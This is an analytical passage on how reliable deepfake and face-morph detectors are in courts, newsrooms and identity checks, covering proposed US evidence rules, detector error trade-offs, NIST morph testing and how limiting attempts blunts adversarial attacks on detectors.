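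A proposed addition to the federal rules, Rule 901(c), would make false alarms more harmful. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet this higher standard, because the witness may have been fooled too.

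A detector's false alarm could help a challenger meet the initial requirement for disputing a genuine recording, and leave the recording's owner with a burden that is hard to meet. Judges might not demand much more than a detector's output. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* summarises the survey's 679 written answers on what a challenger should have to show. In 42% of them, minimal evidence such as an affidavit or technical evidence was enough, while expert evidence was required in only 3%.

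Another proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to evidence that AI produces, including a detector's verdict, when a party offers it without an expert. One redraft would go further and require an expert whom the other side can cross-examine at trial.

The notes to the redrafts suggest that judges consider whether the system was validated in conditions similar to those of the case, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it. These criteria affect the choice of defence. TRIM's random cropping, for example, makes its labels hard to reproduce unless the expert fixes the random choices. Giving opposing parties access is reasonable, but it also gives future forgers more opportunity to study the detector. A court should therefore give little weight to robustness that a developer measured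 only against attackers without such access.

Neither rule was in force in late 2026. Public comment on Rule 707 ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer, and drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The US Justice Department objected that nobody had shown a need for the rule and that it would make trials more complex and expensive. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on Rule 707 for now and said the committee would study it further, together with deepfakes.

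The committee discussed deepfakes again in October, when Rule 901(c) was still a working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

At the October meeting, Anderson said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. News coverage, including IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), emphasised the industry's warnings. Anderson's prediction goes further than the experimental evidence supports, since detectors trained on modern generators still reach a high AUROC on clean images. The prediction is more plausible for images that a forger has adapted to a particular detector.

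The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight facts describe what a person can see or hear in the item itself. A forger cannot remove the other problems by perturbing the pixels, which is a good reason to treat a detector as one source of evidence among several.

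Newsrooms face a similar trade-off between errors but have less time and often no original file. According to CBS News, after a missile hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. An editor who publishes a fabricated video of this kind spreads a false accusation, while one who rejects a genuine video suppresses evidence of who was responsible. Governments also have the means and the motive to attack a detector, so the attack rate may be far higher for such footage than for ordinary pictures.

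Much of the material a newsroom checks arrives through social networks, so it needs a detector that withstands compression whether or not it expects an attack. It can then add an adversarially hardened detector as a second check. Suppose that half of the doubtful images are fake and that forgers have attacked a fifth of those fakes. On 100 images, the standard version of UnivFD would catch 26 of the 50 fakes, and the version hardened at 4/255 would catch 25. If their errors were independent, sending a reporter every image that either version flagged would catch 37 fakes, but the number of genuine images flagged would rise from between two and three to about five. The real gain would be smaller, because both versions are based on CLIP and probably make some of the same mistakes.

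This arrangement suits newsrooms and courts because a flag leads to more checking instead of an automatic label. It would be a poor defence if people treated an unflagged image as proven genuine.

### Identity checks

Identity checks have the most determined attackers, because a successful fake can get them a passport or access to an account. When the classifier misses a fake, the organisation or its customers bear the loss. False alarms mainly harm legitimate applicants, who face delays or rejection, but a business may also lose them as customers.

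Passport agencies are particularly concerned about morphs, photographs that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same document. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a report published by NIST, the US standards institute, Ngan and Grother (2025) advise agencies on detecting morphs. They write that the prevalence of morphs is unknown, and that the known cases came to light through traditional border and immigration work.

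Ordinary processing such as printing and scanning can also remove visible traces of blending from a morph, and a forger may use it deliberately. A detector for printed photographs therefore needs printed and scanned images in its training data, just as a platform's detector needs compressed ones.

NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing test programme, reports each detector's miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.3%. This makes detectors easier to compare than a single accuracy figure would. An agency can also use the false alarm rate to estimate how many unnecessary investigations it would face. With 10,000 genuine applications a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30, and a rate of 1% would mean 100.

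One of the leading detectors catches about 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. If one application in 1,000 contained a morph, an agency using it would investigate about 14 genuine applicants for every morph it caught, or about 139 if the share were one in 10,000.

That detector compares the suspect photograph with another picture of the applicant, while others examine only the suspect photograph. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts* reports that single-image detectors can catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they were trained on morphs made by the same software, but otherwise may catch under 40%. Detectors that use a second photograph catch between 72% and 90%.

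The choice between the two types also has a break-even rate, which here depends on the share of morphs made with unfamiliar software instead of the share of images attacked. If the single-image detector catches 100% of familiar morphs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, a detector that catches 72% of both is better when more than 47% of morphs come from unfamiliar software. If that detector catches 90% of both, the threshold falls to 17%. Forgers can choose their software, so an agency that already has a trusted photograph should usually compare the submitted image with it. The trusted photograph adds evidence that makes detection more robust, without the agency having to train a detector to ignore faint traces.

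A false alarm does less harm when a person reviews it. Ngan and Grother recommend that staff look for visible defects, check the file's metadata, compare the picture with the applicant's earlier photographs and, if necessary, ask the person to have a new photograph taken under supervision. They suggest a high detection threshold where morphs are unlikely and reviewers are few. For remote enrolment, they describe a lower threshold, with flagged applicants sent to a staffed office if one is accessible.

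Remote checks also use liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. This differs from finding traces of generation or editing because it covers physical tricks, such as holding up a printed photograph. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems against set limits for misses and false alarms (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). Only one of the 12 systems that required no action from the user met the limit for misses. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users.

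Another system, which did require users to perform an action, missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. If 1% of applicants are impostors, the reduction in misses justifies the extra rejections only if a miss does more harm than about 320 rejections. If 0.1% are impostors, the threshold is over 3,200. A bank that could lose an entire account balance might accept the extra rejections at the 1% rate, but a service that loses little from each fraud would not.

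An identity check can be unreliable even when one part of it performs well. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the same programme tested seven systems that validate identity documents, and that one met the security target and a different one met the usability target.

These tests don't measure how detectors cope with adversarial perturbations of face swaps. The most relevant result is the one that Khan and colleagues obtained on FaceForensics++, where their method AFSL lowered clean AUROC from 0.915 to 0.898 and raised AUROC under attack from 0.011 to 0.807. To apply the break-even formula, suppose that scores follow normal distributions of equal width and that attackers change only fakes:

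| False alarm rate | Extra clean fakes missed | Extra attacked fakes caught | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | 14 points | 28% |
| 5% | 6 points | 34 points | 14% |

An identity service that can fall back on staff could tolerate the 5% rate, and hardening would then be worthwhile if forgers attacked more than about one fake in seven. That seems plausible for organised fraud, but it is an assumption. At either rate, the hardened detector would miss at least two-thirds of attacked fakes, so the service needs other defences.

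The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as the detector. In *Nearly Solved?*, Levy and Liebmann (2024) attacked two face-swap detectors with a perturbation budget of 10/255, using only the detectors' responses. The attack succeeded on about 70% of the fakes that one detector had previously caught, and on about 30% for a detector based on CLIP. Against the weaker detector, it took an average of 1,010 queries per batch of images. Both detectors performed poorly even without an attack, so these success rates are weak evidence about stronger detectors. But a service that limits attempts and hides its scores would make this kind of attack much harder.

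Limits on attempts also help against perturbations that a forger has prepared on other models (surrogates). In Mamede and colleagues' tests, a perturbation from a single surrogate usually failed, but a forger with unlimited attempts can try perturbations from many surrogates.

Retrying also changes the value of hardening. Take the first invented detector pair from the break-even calculations, in which hardening lowers the miss rate on attacked fakes from 90% to 30% but raises the other two error rates. Suppose that 1% of applicants are fraudulent, that a miss costs as much as 50 rejected customers, and that a fraudster submits a different fake each time with an independent chance of success. Genuine customers may fail every time, perhaps because of their phone's camera, or their errors may be independent:

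| Attempts allowed | Break-even if customers keep failing | Break-even if customers' errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 29% | 20% |
| 10 | none | 89% |

With ten attempts, a fraudster who attacks the hardened detector succeeds 97% of the time, so hardening prevents almost no fraud. Hardening also helps fraudsters who submit unaltered fakes and wait for the detector to make an ordinary mistake. An operator should therefore limit attempts before paying for a hardened detector, and should send customers who reach the limit to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them.

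Identity checks also offer the best opportunity to measure the missing rates. According to Biometric Update, Mei Ngan has suggested running morph detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. If a detector caught 72% of morphs in testing and worked equally well on the agency's photographs, 36 confirmed cases would imply a true number of about 50. To estimate the attack rate, a service could examine fakes it discovered by other means, such as customers' fraud reports or in-person checks, because counting only the fakes its detector flagged would leave out successful attacks.
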